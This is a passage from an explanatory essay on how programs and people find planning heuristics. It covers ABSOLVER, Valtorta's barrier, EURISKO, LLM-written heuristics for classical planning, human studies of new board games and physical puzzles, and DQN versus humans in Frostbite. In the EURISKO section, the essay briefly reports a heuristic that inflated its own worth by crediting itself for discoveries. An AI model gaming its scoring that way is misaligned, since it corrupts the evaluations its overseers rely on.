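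Absolver II derives the Manhattan distance by deleting every mention of the empty square from the description of the 8-puzzle. The tiles then no longer block each other, so the program splits the puzzle into eight independent problems with one tile each and adds up the lengths of their solutions. The program rediscovered several well-known heuristics this way and found the first effective admissible heuristic for Rubik's Cube. People can be slow to find such heuristics. Prieditis points out that mathematicians were discussing the travelling salesperson problem (finding the shortest tour of a set of cities) by 1931, but a good admissible heuristic for it took another forty years.

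ABSOLVER derives a heuristic from a simplified problem, but it has to search for a simplification worth using. People also supplied the catalogue, and Prieditis chose its entries partly because he knew they could produce existing heuristics. He proves that for any admissible heuristic, some abstraction yields a heuristic at least as accurate. But the proof builds that abstraction from the original heuristic, so it doesn't help find new heuristics.

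### When a heuristic costs as much as it saves

A derived heuristic is useful only if working it out takes less effort than it saves. In *A Result on the Computational Complexity of Heuristic Estimates* (1983; journal version 1984), Valtorta proved that one natural method can never meet this condition. The method runs A* on the original problem and computes each heuristic estimate it needs by blind search in a version of the problem with fewer constraints. The positions it expands across the two problems include every position that a blind search of the original would have expanded.

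Suppose the shortest solution takes 20 moves and A* skips a position m that lies 5 moves from the start. It can do so only if h(m) is at least 15. By skipping m, A* avoids expanding positions beyond m that a blind search would have expanded, all of which are less than 15 moves from m. But to find that h(m) is at least 15, the program had to expand every position less than 15 moves from m in the relaxed problem. Removing constraints never moves positions further apart, so these include all the positions that A* avoided expanding.

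Valtorta concludes that it is inefficient to compute heuristics "by solving auxiliary problems with a trial and error strategy", by which he means one that backtracks. His count assumes that an expansion in the relaxed problem takes no less work than one in the original, which he admits is a serious shortcoming. His conclusion doesn't apply to the Manhattan distance, because a program can add up eight distances without searching. But someone has to notice that this shortcut exists, and Valtorta thought getting a program to recognise such shortcuts was beyond the state of the art. ABSOLVER's six ways to speed up a problem were an attempt to get a program to do this.

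Holte, Perez and colleagues (1995), in *Hierarchical A\**, call the limit "Valtorta's barrier" and report how often Absolver II got past it on 13 problems. Removing detail was enough in two. In five others, the program also needed its speed-ups to produce a heuristic that saved more computation than it used, and in the remaining six it produced no such heuristic.

Holte and colleagues escape the barrier by merging positions instead of removing constraints. Valtorta's proof assumes that the relaxed problem has the same positions as the original. If many positions become one, a single expansion can do the work of many. Their example is a square grid on which you have to get from the bottom left corner to the bottom right. On a 100 × 100 grid, a blind search expands 4,950 squares. If you ignore height, each column becomes a single position, and about 100 expansions give the exact distance to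 the goal from every column. A* then goes straight along the bottom row, for a total of about 200. (The floor strategy in the Günne building makes a similar saving.)

Real puzzles gave much smaller gains. Holte and colleagues tested the idea on eight search spaces, with 200 problems in each. Their first version expanded more positions than blind search in all eight, and over 17 times as many in the Towers of Hanoi. Storing the results of earlier searches brought the count below blind search in five spaces. The count fell below blind search in all eight only after they tried several group sizes in each space and kept the best, which is trial and error by the experimenters. Even then, the program took longer than blind search in five of the eight spaces.

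Valtorta's result concerns the search needed to solve one problem, so a program can also get around it by reusing stored results across many problems. A *pattern database* stores the fewest moves needed to solve each arrangement of some of the tiles, and a program can consult it for every later puzzle with the same goal. *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* reports that these databases cut the number of positions generated in the 15-puzzle by a factor of 10,000 compared with the Manhattan distance. The program does a great deal of searching once, to build the database, and someone who sees only its later performance could easily mistake the result of that search for insight.

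### Whether trained networks would learn to plan this way

Wentworth (2022), in *What's General-Purpose Search*, thinks people plan by relaxing problems, which means temporarily ignoring some of the constraints, and that neural networks might come to do so through training. He takes the example of a trip to the grocery store. You need a free hour, a shop near wherever you will be, and a way to get frozen food home before it melts. If your calendar is tight, you first find a free slot, ignoring everything else, and then bring the other constraints back in. The free slot works as a heuristic because it rules out most plans early, so you don't have to compare hundreds of complete plans.

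Heuristics are usually specific to some type of problem, so Wentworth asks how a planner that depends on them could be general. One answer is that relaxation produces new heuristics on demand. The other is that heuristics tend to depend much more on the environment than on the goal. "Find a free slot first" is equally useful for planning a workout or a holiday, as long as you are short of time.

He argues that training a neural network favours compact solutions. If a solution needs fewer of the network's parameters, the rest can take almost any value, so more parameter settings implement it and training is more likely to find one of them. A network that faces many different problems could store a separate method for each, but a general search procedure with a heuristics generator would take less space. The procedure can also call itself, which requires it to accept any goal. For example,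 to plan a drive from Los Angeles to Seattle, it can first plan a drive to Sacramento.

Ivan Vendrov accepts in the comments that relaxation is a strong argument for expecting this kind of search, but he rejects the argument from compactness. He thinks networks generalise because training keeps their parameter values small, which isn't the same as making the solution short to describe. If most parameters were free to vary, he argues, engineers should be able to shrink a large language model by a factor of 10 to 100, but in practice he sees a factor of about two before performance drops sharply. Lucius Bushnaq replies that having half the parameters free would already be a lot, and that his unpublished mathematics suggests small parameter values and simple solutions may go together.

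Leon Lang doubts that relaxation removes the need for trial and error, since you or your calendar program still have to go through the slots to find a free one. Wentworth answers that trying things out is fine for a small problem, and that most of the work is breaking a big problem into small ones. He is probably right about efficiency, but this means his planner still makes simulated attempts, though far fewer of them.

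Lang also points out that "relax the problem" isn't a clear instruction, because you already need a sense of how the problem divides into parts. This seems to me the more serious difficulty, since relaxation explains how a mind could turn a good description into a heuristic, but not how it gets the description. A person writes out the list of constraints for FF and ABSOLVER, and ABSOLVER still has to search for the ones to drop. Wentworth's shopper starts with the calendar because time is scarce, which people presumably know from many earlier weeks.

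Ruthenis argues that agents in the real world often face situations unlike any they have met before, and can't learn by trial and error when mistakes are fatal. This would favour general search directly, whether or not training prefers compact solutions. Wentworth calls the point very important. Even if a planner that uses general search would be useful, training can only produce one by building it in small steps. Wentworth presents relaxation as proof that general heuristics generators can exist, but doesn't give an example of a trained network that contains one.

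### EURISKO and rules that change rules

Relaxation is a fixed method for making heuristics. Douglas Lenat wanted a program that could also improve its methods. His remark about compiled hindsight came from his work on two programs, AM, which explored elementary mathematics, and EURISKO, its successor from the late 1970s and early 1980s.

EURISKO stored each heuristic as a record with separate slots for its conditions, its actions, its past results and a number for its worth. Ordinary concepts had the same format, so heuristics could operate on other heuristics. One heuristic was, roughly, that if an operation has had some good results but more than four-fifths of its results are bad, the program should consider narrower versions of it. For example, if a rule for designing warships seldom helped, EURISKO would add "specialise this rule" to its list of tasks. When it reached that task, it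 would use other heuristics to pick a slot, such as the rule's conditions, and replace the contents with something stricter. It then used the new rule alongside the old one and adjusted the new rule's worth according to its results. The heuristic for narrowing operations also had mostly bad results, so EURISKO could apply it to itself.

EURISKO's best-known success was in Traveller: Trillion Credit Squadron, a game in which players design fleets of spaceships under long, complicated rules. Lenat entered a fleet of mostly slow, heavily armoured ships in the 1981 national tournament and won. He won again in 1982, after the organisers had changed the rules. EURISKO developed its designs by simulating battles each night, and in the mornings Lenat reviewed the results and decided what to keep. He credited 60% of the win to himself and 40% to the program. He didn't publish the code at the time,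 so other researchers couldn't check that estimate.

By Lenat's own account, EURISKO was mainly a trial-and-error learner. Its heuristics made the trials much better than random, but which designs survived depended on the battle results and on Lenat's choices. The scoring could also go wrong. One heuristic that EURISKO created reached almost the highest possible worth by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program found something valuable.

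Lenat later traced much of AM's success to LISP, the language he wrote it in. Short mathematical definitions in LISP often turn into other meaningful definitions after a small change, so AM's random-looking edits succeeded unusually often. In fields without such a notation, most edits produce nonsense. Lenat had to design EURISKO's slots in an attempt to make small changes meaningful in those fields too.

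### Heuristics written by language models

Language models can propose sensible code changes far more often than AM did. In *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) asked several models to write heuristics as Python functions that estimate the distance to the goal. The prompt contained a formal description of a domain, two sample tasks from it, example heuristics for two other domains, and a list of common mistakes.

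Corrêa and colleagues sent the model the same prompt 25 times for each of eight domains. They ran each of the 25 functions on 99 training tasks, with a limit of five minutes per task, and kept the one that solved the most, choosing the faster one if there was a tie. They never returned the results to the model for revision. They then tested the chosen function on 90 new tasks per domain, most of them much larger than the training tasks. In Blocksworld, where the planner rearranges stacks of blocks, the largest task had 29 blocks in training and 488 in the test.

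DeepSeek R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, had the best results. Corrêa and colleagues ran its heuristics in Pyperplan, a slow Python planner made for teaching, and compared them with standard heuristics run in both Pyperplan and Fast Downward, a much faster planner written in C++.

| Heuristic | Planner | Test tasks solved, out of 720 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Pyperplan | 120 |
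| FF | Pyperplan | 243 |
| Written by DeepSeek R1 | Pyperplan | 373 |
| FF | Fast Downward | 295 |
| Additive, the best of six standard heuristics | Fast Downward | 324 |
| Learned from training tasks in each domain | Fast Downward | 371 |

R1's lead comes from two domains. Its heuristics solved 66 tasks in Blocksworld and 70 in Spanner, while the additive heuristic solved 44 and 30. In the other six domains combined, R1's heuristics solved 237 tasks and the additive heuristic solved 250, although R1's had to run in the slower planner.

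Spanner is a good example of what a rule for one domain can add. An agent walks down a one-way corridor, picks up spanners and tightens nuts at the end. Each spanner works only once, so the task becomes unsolvable if the agent walks past one it needs. FF ignores delete lists, so in its calculation a spanner is never used up and one is enough for every nut. It therefore can't detect the mistake if the agent has even one unused spanner. R1's function assigns each loose nut the nearest available spanner and adds a large penalty if there are too few. The prompt didn't contain this idea, so R1 either derived it from the description or adapted something from its training data. Blocksworld has been a standard example in AI for decades and was almost certainly in R1's training data.

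The testing also contributed. Corrêa and colleagues needed up to 25 × 99 = 2,475 trial runs per domain to get a heuristic, and 8.5% of R1's functions crashed on every training task. In a preliminary experiment with another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, results improved most between one candidate and five, and 100 candidates were little better than 25 in the two domains where they tried it. This suggests that a single attempt is often poor but that a few more usually produce a good one. For numeric planning, *Successor-Generator Planning with LLM-generated Heuristics* (Tuisov, Vernik and Shleyfman, 2025) used language models to write heuristics in Rust. Corrêa and colleagues observe that these heuristics examined fewer states than the standard ones on only one task, so their advantage may come mostly from being quick to compute.

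FF's heuristic works in any domain, whereas each of R1's functions works in only one. Gestrin and Seipp (2026), in *LLM-Evolved Domain-Independent Heuristics for Symbolic AI Planning*, used language models to look for heuristics as general as FF's. Their program repeatedly picks an existing heuristic, has a language model rewrite its C++ code, tests the result on up to 100 training tasks, and stores it if it is the best among heuristics that are similarly fast and guide the search similarly well. A slow but accurate heuristic therefore doesn't have to compete with a fast and crude one. They did 18 runs of 320 rounds each, half starting from FF and half from a heuristic that gives no guidance.

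The best evolved heuristic solved 368 of 720 test tasks, compared with 352 for the strongest of 19 standard heuristics and 350 for FF. (FF solved only 295 in Corrêa and colleagues' Fast Downward comparison, so the totals of the two studies aren't comparable.) The margin is small, and Gestrin and Seipp chose which evolved heuristics to highlight by their test results. The best one came from a run that began without guidance, but it is a version of FF with extra penalties, for instance when several actions in the relaxed plan change the same thing. Gestrin and Seipp conclude that the language models had memorised FF. The heuristic's main idea therefore came from decades of human work on planning, which the evolutionary search refined.

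Other runs produced heuristics that don't resemble FF and that Gestrin and Seipp believe are new. One adds up how far each unfinished part of the goal is from completion, giving more weight to parts that many other things depend on. It scored highest in training but solved only 306 test tasks, so selection by trial had favoured a rule that suited the training tasks.

Gestrin and Seipp also varied how much the language models reasoned before writing code. With more reasoning, fewer heuristics failed to compile or run, but those that worked were no better on average. Scores rose steadily over the rounds of testing and rewriting and were still rising slowly near the end. In this system, at least, the improvement came mainly from generate-and-test. The study had only three runs per setting and didn't try the highest levels of reasoning, so a stronger model might derive more of the answer before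 the first test.

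## How people handle board games and physical puzzles they have never seen

FF can start on a problem as soon as it has the description, without practising on similar ones. Ruthenis expects people to do much the same in his thought experiment about forgetting tic-tac-toe. Psychologists have tested something close to this by inventing board games and asking people to judge or play them from the rules alone.

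### Judging a game from its rules

*People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (Collins, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers more than 1,000 people and 121 two-player games. In most of the games, players take turns placing pieces on a grid and try to get a certain number in a row. The boards with edges range from a strip of five squares to a 10 × 10 grid, and three boards have no edges. Some games allow only diagonal lines, while others exclude them. In some, one player places two pieces on the first turn or needs a shorter line to win. Ten are *misère* games, in which whoever completes a line loses.

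One group of 238 people judged the games without playing them. Each person read the rules of ten games and of ordinary tic-tac-toe, saw an empty board, and had to think for at least a minute before answering. They then estimated how likely a draw was and how likely the first player was to win if there was no draw. These two answers give the game's expected payoff for the first player, counting a win as 1, a loss as −1 and a draw as 0:

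payoff = P(no draw) × [P(win, if no draw) − P(loss, if no draw)]

If someone thinks a game has a 40% chance of ending in a draw, and that the first player otherwise has a 75% chance of winning, they estimate the first player's expected payoff as 0.6 × (0.75 − 0.25) = 0.3. They therefore think going first is an advantage.

### A player that looks one move ahead

Collins and colleagues explain these judgments with a program they call the Intuitive Gamer. One part chooses moves, and the other simulates whole games by making the first part play against itself.

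To choose a move, the program gives every empty square a score. An earlier version of the paper, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025), sets out the formula:

V = 2^(n₁) + 2^(n₂) + 2^(1 − d)

- n₁ measures the player's own progress. It is the length of the longest unbroken line that the move would make, ignoring lines that can no longer grow into a winning one. A piece that touches none of the player's other pieces scores 0, and a winning line gets an extra 1.
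- n₂ measures blocking. It is the length of the line that the opponent would make by taking the same square, minus 0.5 because people tend to care more about attack than defence. There is no deduction if the opponent's line would win.
- d is the distance from the centre of the board, on a scale where a corner is 1.

The program then picks a square at random, with probability proportional to e^V, so it usually takes a high-scoring square but not always the highest.

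Suppose three in a row wins on a 3 × 3 board, but diagonals don't count. X went first, and now it is O's turn:

```
X X _
_ O _
_ _ _
```

These are the scores for O, with rounded figures:

| Square | Own line | Blocking | Centre | Total | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top right | 1 | 8 | 1 | 10 | 86% |
| Middle left | 4 | 2.83 | 1.23 | 8.05 | 12% |
| Middle right | 4 | 0.71 | 1.23 | 5.93 | 1.5% |
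| Bottom middle | 1 | 0.71 | 1.23 | 2.93 | under 0.1% |
| Either bottom corner | 1 | 0.71 | 1 | 2.71 | under 0.1% |

The top right square scores 2³ = 8 for blocking because X would win there. It adds nothing to O's own lines, so the term for those is 2⁰ = 1. The middle left square is next best because it makes two in a row for O and blocks X's left column. The bottom middle square would put two O's together in the middle column, but X already holds the top of that column, so O can't complete it and the pair doesn't count.

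If diagonals did count, the top right square would also give O two in a row on a diagonal. The square's total would rise to 13, and the program would choose it 99% of the time. A change in the rules therefore changes the program's play without any practice. The program looks only one step ahead. A careful player would block every time in this position, but the program models beginners, who sometimes miss things.

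The second part judges a game by playing it through about six times and counting the results. If the first player wins four of the six, loses one and draws one, the estimated payoff is (4 − 1)/6 = 0.5.

### Shallow play fits people best

Collins and colleagues compared the Intuitive Gamer with two stronger programs and a weaker one. The "Expert Gamer" looks about five moves ahead and scores the whole board. Monte Carlo tree search, which many strong game-playing programs use, evaluates positions by playing out thousands of random games from them. The weaker program moves at random. R² is the share of the game-to-game variation in people's average payoff judgments that a program's estimates account for. The last column covers the 78 games for which the researchers could work out or estimate the result of best play.

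| | Positions examined per move | Fit to people's judgments (R²) | Right about the result of best play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intuitive Gamer | 57 | 0.81 | 75% |
| Expert Gamer | 31,418 | 0.65 | 92% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 523,297 | 0.60 | 91% |
| Random moves | – | 0.47 | 57% |
| People | – | 0.82 | 69% |

The 0.82 in the last row is the agreement between one half of the participants and the other. No model could be expected to do much better than that, and the Intuitive Gamer almost reaches it. People were right about best play less often than the strong programs, which suggests that they weren't searching deeply. (Monte Carlo tree search has an unfair advantage in the last column, because its own estimates supplied some of the right answers.)

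Ruthenis predicted that people's imaginary games wouldn't begin with random moves, and the gap between 0.81 and 0.47 supports him. If people imagine games at all, they seem to imagine players who already pursue a goal and block each other. Some randomness still improves the fit, which fell to 0.53 when the researchers made the Intuitive Gamer always take the highest-scoring square.

People might instead judge a game by reading features off the rules, without imagining any play. Collins and colleagues tested this with a statistical model given only yes-or-no facts about the rules, such as whether diagonals count and whether both players need the same line. It reached an R² of 0.33 on games that weren't used to fit it. This is good evidence against very crude shortcuts, but it doesn't rule out fuller analysis of the rules, such as counting winning lines or looking for symmetries.

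The figure of six imagined games is less certain than the model's fit, because the researchers inferred the number from how much the roughly twenty people who judged each game disagreed. The more games each person imagined, the closer their estimates should have been. Between five and seven games gave about the right spread, or perhaps four if people sometimes stop an imagined game before the end. But people also differ in experience and effort, which would spread their answers out even if each person imagined many more games. An earlier version of the model, in *People use fast, goal-directed simulation to reason about novel games* (Zhang, Collins and colleagues, 2024), used 20 partly finished games.

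Some direct evidence suggests that people try games out. Participants could place pieces on an on-screen practice board while they thought, and they started on a clean board 1.6 times per game on average. According to Zhang and colleagues, many appeared to play against an imaginary opponent, often not very well. Others just seemed to click around.

Even if the Intuitive Gamer model is right about the games people imagine, imagining them isn't trial-and-error learning. The model chooses moves the same way in its sixth simulated game as in its first, and uses the results only to estimate who will win, so it doesn't get better at playing.

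### Playing for the first time

Judging a game is different from playing it, so Collins and colleagues also had 302 people play one another online. Each person played one round each of tic-tac-toe and five new games, with a 50-cent bonus for every win. Across 9,892 moves, the Intuitive Gamer gave the move a person actually made, on average, about 1.7 times the probability that the Expert Gamer gave it and about twice the probability of a random guess. This improvement is useful but not enormous, and much of what beginners do remains unpredictable.

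The researchers then treated each person's moves as a mixture of the three programs. The Intuitive Gamer made up more than half of the mixture for 243 of the 302 players and was the largest component in 37 of the 41 games. Late in a game, programs that searched more deeply matched people's moves about as well, perhaps because people found it easier to think ahead with fewer squares left.

Another 314 people watched recordings of these games and, whenever the video paused, marked where they thought the next player should go. The Intuitive Gamer again came closest to their answers. The Expert Gamer did worse than random choice, partly because it often put most of its probability on strong moves that don't look strong to a beginner.

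The formula fit people's moves and predictions much worse when the researchers removed either the attacking or the blocking term. Removing the preference for the centre made a difference only in the playing study, probably because that preference matters most for the opening moves, which the watchers never had to predict. Ruthenis's example rule, that the centre is a good square, therefore seems to be a real but minor part of how beginners play.

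### Whether the players derived their heuristics from the rules

These results support the weaker version of Ruthenis's claim. People played new games sensibly in their first round, and the program that best describes their play uses a few rules of thumb and hardly any search. Collins and colleagues write that the scoring function "could be easily constructed from understanding the rules". This is plausible, because a player who knows how to win can work out that they should make progress towards a line and block the other player's.

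But the experiments don't show that people constructed these heuristics on the spot. Collins and colleagues, some of whom are expert board game players, took the heuristics from earlier studies of similar games and from their own intuitions. Most of the participants who answered a question about their experience knew tic-tac-toe, though few knew gomoku, the game of five in a row. A tic-tac-toe player already knows to extend their own line and block their opponent's. To play four in a row on a 7 × 7 board, they only need to replace "three" with "four". Using new rules this quickly is more than the matchbox machine MENACE could do, but it is much easier than inventing a heuristic for an unfamiliar kind of game.

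The misère games are a better test because, as in the hospital with the unusual room numbers, people know the full rules but will lose if they follow their old habit of making lines. If people easily derived good heuristics from rules, they should have a clear idea of what to do here too.

Misère games were among the main failures of the Intuitive Gamer, both for the moves that people made and for the moves that watchers recommended. In one example that the researchers show, people spread their predictions over more squares than either the Intuitive Gamer or the Expert Gamer did. This might mean that people had no confident rule for a game in which lines are bad. They might also have had several different rules, or a good one that the formula doesn't capture. A poor fit isn't the same thing as poor play, so the result counts against this particular model more clearly than against people's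 ability to derive heuristics. (People didn't dislike such games. The one that a separate group of 246 people expected to be the most fun was a misère game on a 5 × 5 board.)

Collins and colleagues acknowledge that their games are new examples of a familiar genre, and that all are competitive two-player games in which nothing is hidden. It isn't clear what the heuristics would become in chess or Go, or whether beginners at those games would also look ahead so little. The model also doesn't explain how people learn its heuristics or adapt them, within a game or between games, which is most of what the two accounts of general intelligence disagree about.

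### What practice changes

The Expert Gamer is a version of a model that van Opheusden and colleagues developed for *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (2023), a study of four in a row on a 4 × 9 board. *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions*, a study of patients with brain damage that used the same board, puts the number of unfinished positions at about 1.2 × 10^16. The model repeatedly picks a promising position, works out the possible moves from there, scores the results and updates its estimate of how good the first move is. Van Opheusden and colleagues fitted the model to people's choices to estimate how far ahead each player looked, and found that more expert players looked further. For players with hours of practice, the fitted model searches for about 636 rounds per move, which Collins and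 colleagues say is roughly five moves deep.

These experienced players seem to search more, which neither account quite predicts. If practice worked only by storing the results of past searches, as in Barto's "memoized search", they should need to search less. One explanation is that practice makes each step of the search easier or more reliable, which makes it worth looking further. Practice would then improve the planner itself, which Ruthenis usually treats as not needing practice.

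But the comparison between beginners and experts comes from different studies, and people don't always need long practice to plan deeply. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* (2025) gave people puzzles that required planning a route to collect gems, between one and eight steps ahead. At each level of difficulty, the model that best matched people's first plans looked exactly as far ahead as the puzzle required. So a beginner who looks one move ahead in a board game may be choosing not to look further. Looking further is probably less useful against an opponent who can do something unexpected than in a puzzle where nothing moves unless you move it.

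### Physical puzzles and a handful of attempts

Someone who knows the rules of a board game can work out exactly what a move will do, but knowing how physical objects generally behave doesn't tell you exactly where a ball will end up after it hits a ledge. Allen, Smith and Tenenbaum (2019) studied how people cope with this uncertainty in a computer game called Virtual Tools, in *Rapid trial-and-error learning with simulation supports flexible tool use and physical reasoning*.

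Each level shows a two-dimensional scene with a red object, a green goal area and other objects such as ramps, platforms and containers. The player chooses one of three oddly shaped tools and places it somewhere in the scene. Gravity then switches on, everything falls or rolls, and the player can't intervene again. If the red object doesn't reach the green area, the player resets the scene and tries again. In one level, a good solution is to drop a tool on a catapult. In another, the tool has to hold up a seesaw so that a ball can roll across it.

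Ninety-four people tried 14 levels each and could give up on a level after two minutes. They solved 81% of the levels on average and made 4.5 attempts per level. The easiest level took 1.5 attempts on average and the hardest 9.4, and the share of people who solved a level ranged from 31% to 100%.

People usually failed on their first attempt, but that attempt was seldom random. Six pairs of levels looked almost the same, differing only in some detail of the objects or the goal. In four of the pairs, the researchers could tell from people's first placements which version people were playing. The players had no feedback on the level yet, so they must have been responding to the scene itself.

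In later attempts, people learned in more than one way. In the catapult level, many found the right idea at once and only had to adjust the tool's position. One player in a level called Launch (B) seems to have first assumed that the ball would roll, and tried to build a bridge for it. When that failed, the player realised that the ball needed a push. The player took several more tries to find a way to push it by hooking the tool around a ledge, and several more to get the position right.

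### Sample, Simulate, Update

Allen and colleagues explain this behaviour with a model that they call "Sample, Simulate, Update", or SSUP. It works through a level like this:

1. *Sample.* The model picks one of the objects that can move and proposes a place directly above or below it, or slightly to the side. Its prior is that useful actions are ones that affect something. It has no initial preference among the three tools.
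2. *Simulate.* It runs the proposal four times in an internal physics engine. The engine adds random errors to collisions, because people are also bad at predicting exactly how things bounce.
3. *Score.* It notes how close the red object comes to the goal in each run and compares the average with how close the object would have come without the tool. If the ball would normally stop 200 units short but gets within 50 on average with the tool, the score is 1 − 50/200 = 0.75.
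4. *Act or think again.* If the score is high enough, the model tries the placement for real. Otherwise it considers another proposal. After about five without a good one, it tries the best that it has imagined.
5. *Update.* Both real and imagined results change which placements it will propose next. Tools and positions that brought the ball close to the goal become more likely. Now and then the model ignores what it has learned and samples from the original prior, so that it doesn't get stuck on a bad idea.

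At these settings, the model may run about 20 simulations between one real attempt and the next. It needed 4.24 real attempts per level on average, almost the same as people, and it tended to find the same levels hard. The correlation between people and the model across levels was 0.71 for the number of attempts and 0.86 for the share of levels solved. (A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect straight-line match.)

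The researchers then removed parts of the model one at a time. Without the prior, it made more attempts in the wrong areas of the scene. Without simulation, it made actual attempts that could never have worked. Without updating, it didn't concentrate on the more promising placements. All three versions matched people's progress significantly less well than the full model, and they usually needed more attempts.

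A second experiment with 50 new people and ten new levels gave similar results, without any adjustment to the model's settings. The correlations rose to 0.85 for attempts and 0.95 for success. Removing the prior or the simulation again made the model clearly worse at matching people, but the effect of removing the updating was too small to be sure of (p = 0.055). The evidence that people plan with a prior and simulations is therefore stronger than the evidence that they learn within a level in the specific way SSUP does.

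The researchers also tested a program without a physics engine, a deep Q-network, which is a type of neural network that learns which actions lead to reward in each situation. They trained it on 4,500 randomly generated levels and then let it update within each test level, as SSUP does. It performed worst of the serious competitors, solving levels at a rate barely above chance. Here, extensive earlier trial and error didn't produce a prior that was useful in new levels. But this result covers only one design, from 2015, and a larger network or different training might have learned something more general.

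### Why this is trial and error and also something more

People's behaviour in Virtual Tools is trial-and-error learning. SSUP's updating rule is also an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, which it applies to both imagined and real results. The Intuitive Gamer, by contrast, does not learn from the games it imagines, so it plays the last one no better than the first.

But SSUP needs so few real attempts only because it starts with a prior, which narrows down where to look before any simulation, and a physics engine, which rules out most bad ideas before they are tried for real. Counting simulated attempts, SSUP may make dozens at a level, which is still far fewer than a program would need if it placed tools blindly.

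Allen and colleagues built the most useful rule in SSUP, "do something near an object that can move", into the model. SSUP therefore doesn't learn the rule by trying things in the level, but it doesn't generate the rule either, as a heuristics generator would. They also supplied the physics engine, which the model never revises. To check whether people might be learning the physics of the game as they played, they let another version of the model adjust the weight, friction and bounciness of objects. This version explained people's behaviour about as well as one with fixed physics and no updating, so there was no sign that people needed to learn how things move.

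In some ways, people have better heuristics than SSUP does. Allen and colleagues describe a level in which one tool fits suspiciously well into a hole. Many people notice this at once, but the model can't detect it without running a simulation, and it solves the level only 10% of the time. In another level, the best plan is to work backwards from the goal and get a ball over a barrier first. The model only works forwards, so it keeps knocking a different ball a little closer to the goal, and it succeeds 8% of the time. A program that could set such subgoals would be closer to Wentworth's general-purpose search.

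People's heuristics can also hinder them. In a level where they had to tip a ball out of a container, many tried to knock the container over from above. Placing a tool underneath is easier, and the model soon found that solution because its prior favors neither above nor below. People presumably drop things on objects more often than they make things appear underneath them, so their mistake fits the idea that their priors come from experience and not from analyzing the scene.

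### How much people really simulate

All of this assumes that people predict physical events by running something like a physics engine. *Dynamic tracking of objects in the macaque dorsomedial frontal cortex*, a study of monkeys' brains, describes a continuing debate over whether they do. Some experiments suggest that people instead use learned shortcuts that go straight from what they see to a response. Such shortcuts are quick and good enough for many tasks, but they don't adapt well when the task changes. Allen and colleagues show that a model with simulation fits better than the same model without it, but this doesn't rule out every possible set of shortcuts.

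*Reasoning decline during aging under familiar and unfamiliar physics* (2025) adapted levels from Virtual Tools to test prediction separately from the choice of what to try. Participants saw where a tool had already been placed and had to say whether the red object would reach the green area. Some levels used familiar physics and others used unfamiliar physics. In SSUP's terms, this task isolates the "simulate" step, because participants don't need to come up with good ideas about what to try. The unfamiliar physics is useful because shortcuts from everyday life should stop working, while a simulation with the right settings could still give the right answer.

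Even if adults do simulate, they must have acquired their knowledge of tools somehow. *The emergence of use of a rake-like tool* followed infants as they learned to pull in an out-of-reach toy with a rake. When the toy lay inside the rake, almost any movement brought it closer, and infants sometimes succeeded early on. These successes didn't carry over to the harder task, in which the toy lay clear of the rake. Infants needed 23 to 35 trials over four to six sessions to learn that task, and were 16 to 20 months old when they succeeded. They had also grown older between sessions, so practice may not explain all of the improvement. Still, an adult who picks a sensible tool on the first attempt has skipped a stage that took these infants about 28 trials.

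## People and reinforcement learners on the same video games

The deep Q-network (DQN) that did badly at Virtual Tools had been a landmark in 2015, when researchers showed that it could learn 49 games for the Atari 2600 console. It matched or beat a professional games tester on 29 of them, using only the pixels on the screen and the score. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) reports that DQN learned from 200 million frames of each game, which is about 924 hours of play, or 38 days without a break. The tester practised each game for about two hours.

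DQN learns by a version of the update rule V ← V + α(r − V). In many games the reward comes long after the action that earned it, so DQN estimates Q(s, a), the total reward it can expect if it takes action a in situation s and plays its best afterwards. It moves each estimate towards

r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

Here s′ is the next situation, the maximum is over the actions available there, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose a jump earns 10 points, the best action after it has an estimated value of 200, and γ is 0.99. The target is then 10 + 198 = 208, so DQN learns to include later rewards in the jump's value. DQN uses a neural network to calculate Q from the screen, so it can treat similar screens alike, which the matchbox machine MENACE couldn't do. But the network is trained from scratch for each game, so it has to learn to interpret the screen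 as well as how to play.

### Hours of play in Frostbite

One of DQN's worst games was Frostbite, in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between drifting ice floes. Landing on a white floe adds a piece to the igloo and turns the floe blue, and a blue floe adds nothing until it turns white again. The player has to avoid birds, crabs and bears, can collect fish for extra points, and must enter the finished igloo before time runs out.

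Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues (2017), in *Human Learning in Atari*, asked 71 people who had never played Frostbite to try it for at least 15 minutes. They told them which keys to use and left them to work out the rest. Three other groups, of 63 to 72 people each, played under different conditions. One saw the animals only as blurred shapes, one read the game's original manual first, and one first watched a recording of a fairly good player. The table compares their average scores in their first game with the scores that Lake and colleagues report for the tester and for two versions of DQN. (Lake and colleagues give DQN's results as percentages of the tester's score, converted here. The studies measured scores in slightly different ways, so only the large differences matter.)

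| Player | Earlier experience of Frostbite | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Random play | None | 66 |
| Newcomers | None | 356 |
| Newcomers, animals blurred | None | 417 |
| Newcomers who watched a player | 86 seconds of watching | 1,144 |
| Newcomers who read the manual | The manual | 1,848 |
| Professional tester | 2 hours | 4,335 |
| Original DQN | 924 hours | under 434 |
| Improved DQN | 2 hours | under 152 |
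| Improved DQN | 116 hours | about 820 |
| Improved DQN | 231 hours | about 2,000 |
| Improved DQN | 924 hours | about 3,600 |

The newcomers' scores reached the tester's level within 15 minutes. The comparison slightly favors the newcomers, because Tsividis and colleagues plotted each person's best score so far, while the tester's figure is an average. Two of Lake's co-authors also watched two minutes of expert play and then tried the game, scoring 7,810 and 6,710 within 20 minutes.

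The manual mostly describes the objects and the goal, and people who had read it scored five times as much in their first game as people who hadn't. Tsividis and colleagues take this as a sign that people build a model of the game and plan with it, because a manual, unlike a recording, gives a player no successful moves to copy. A heuristics generator should show this kind of improvement when told the rules. But the readers scored less than half as much as the tester, so reading the manual didn't replace practice.

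### One game with its clues removed

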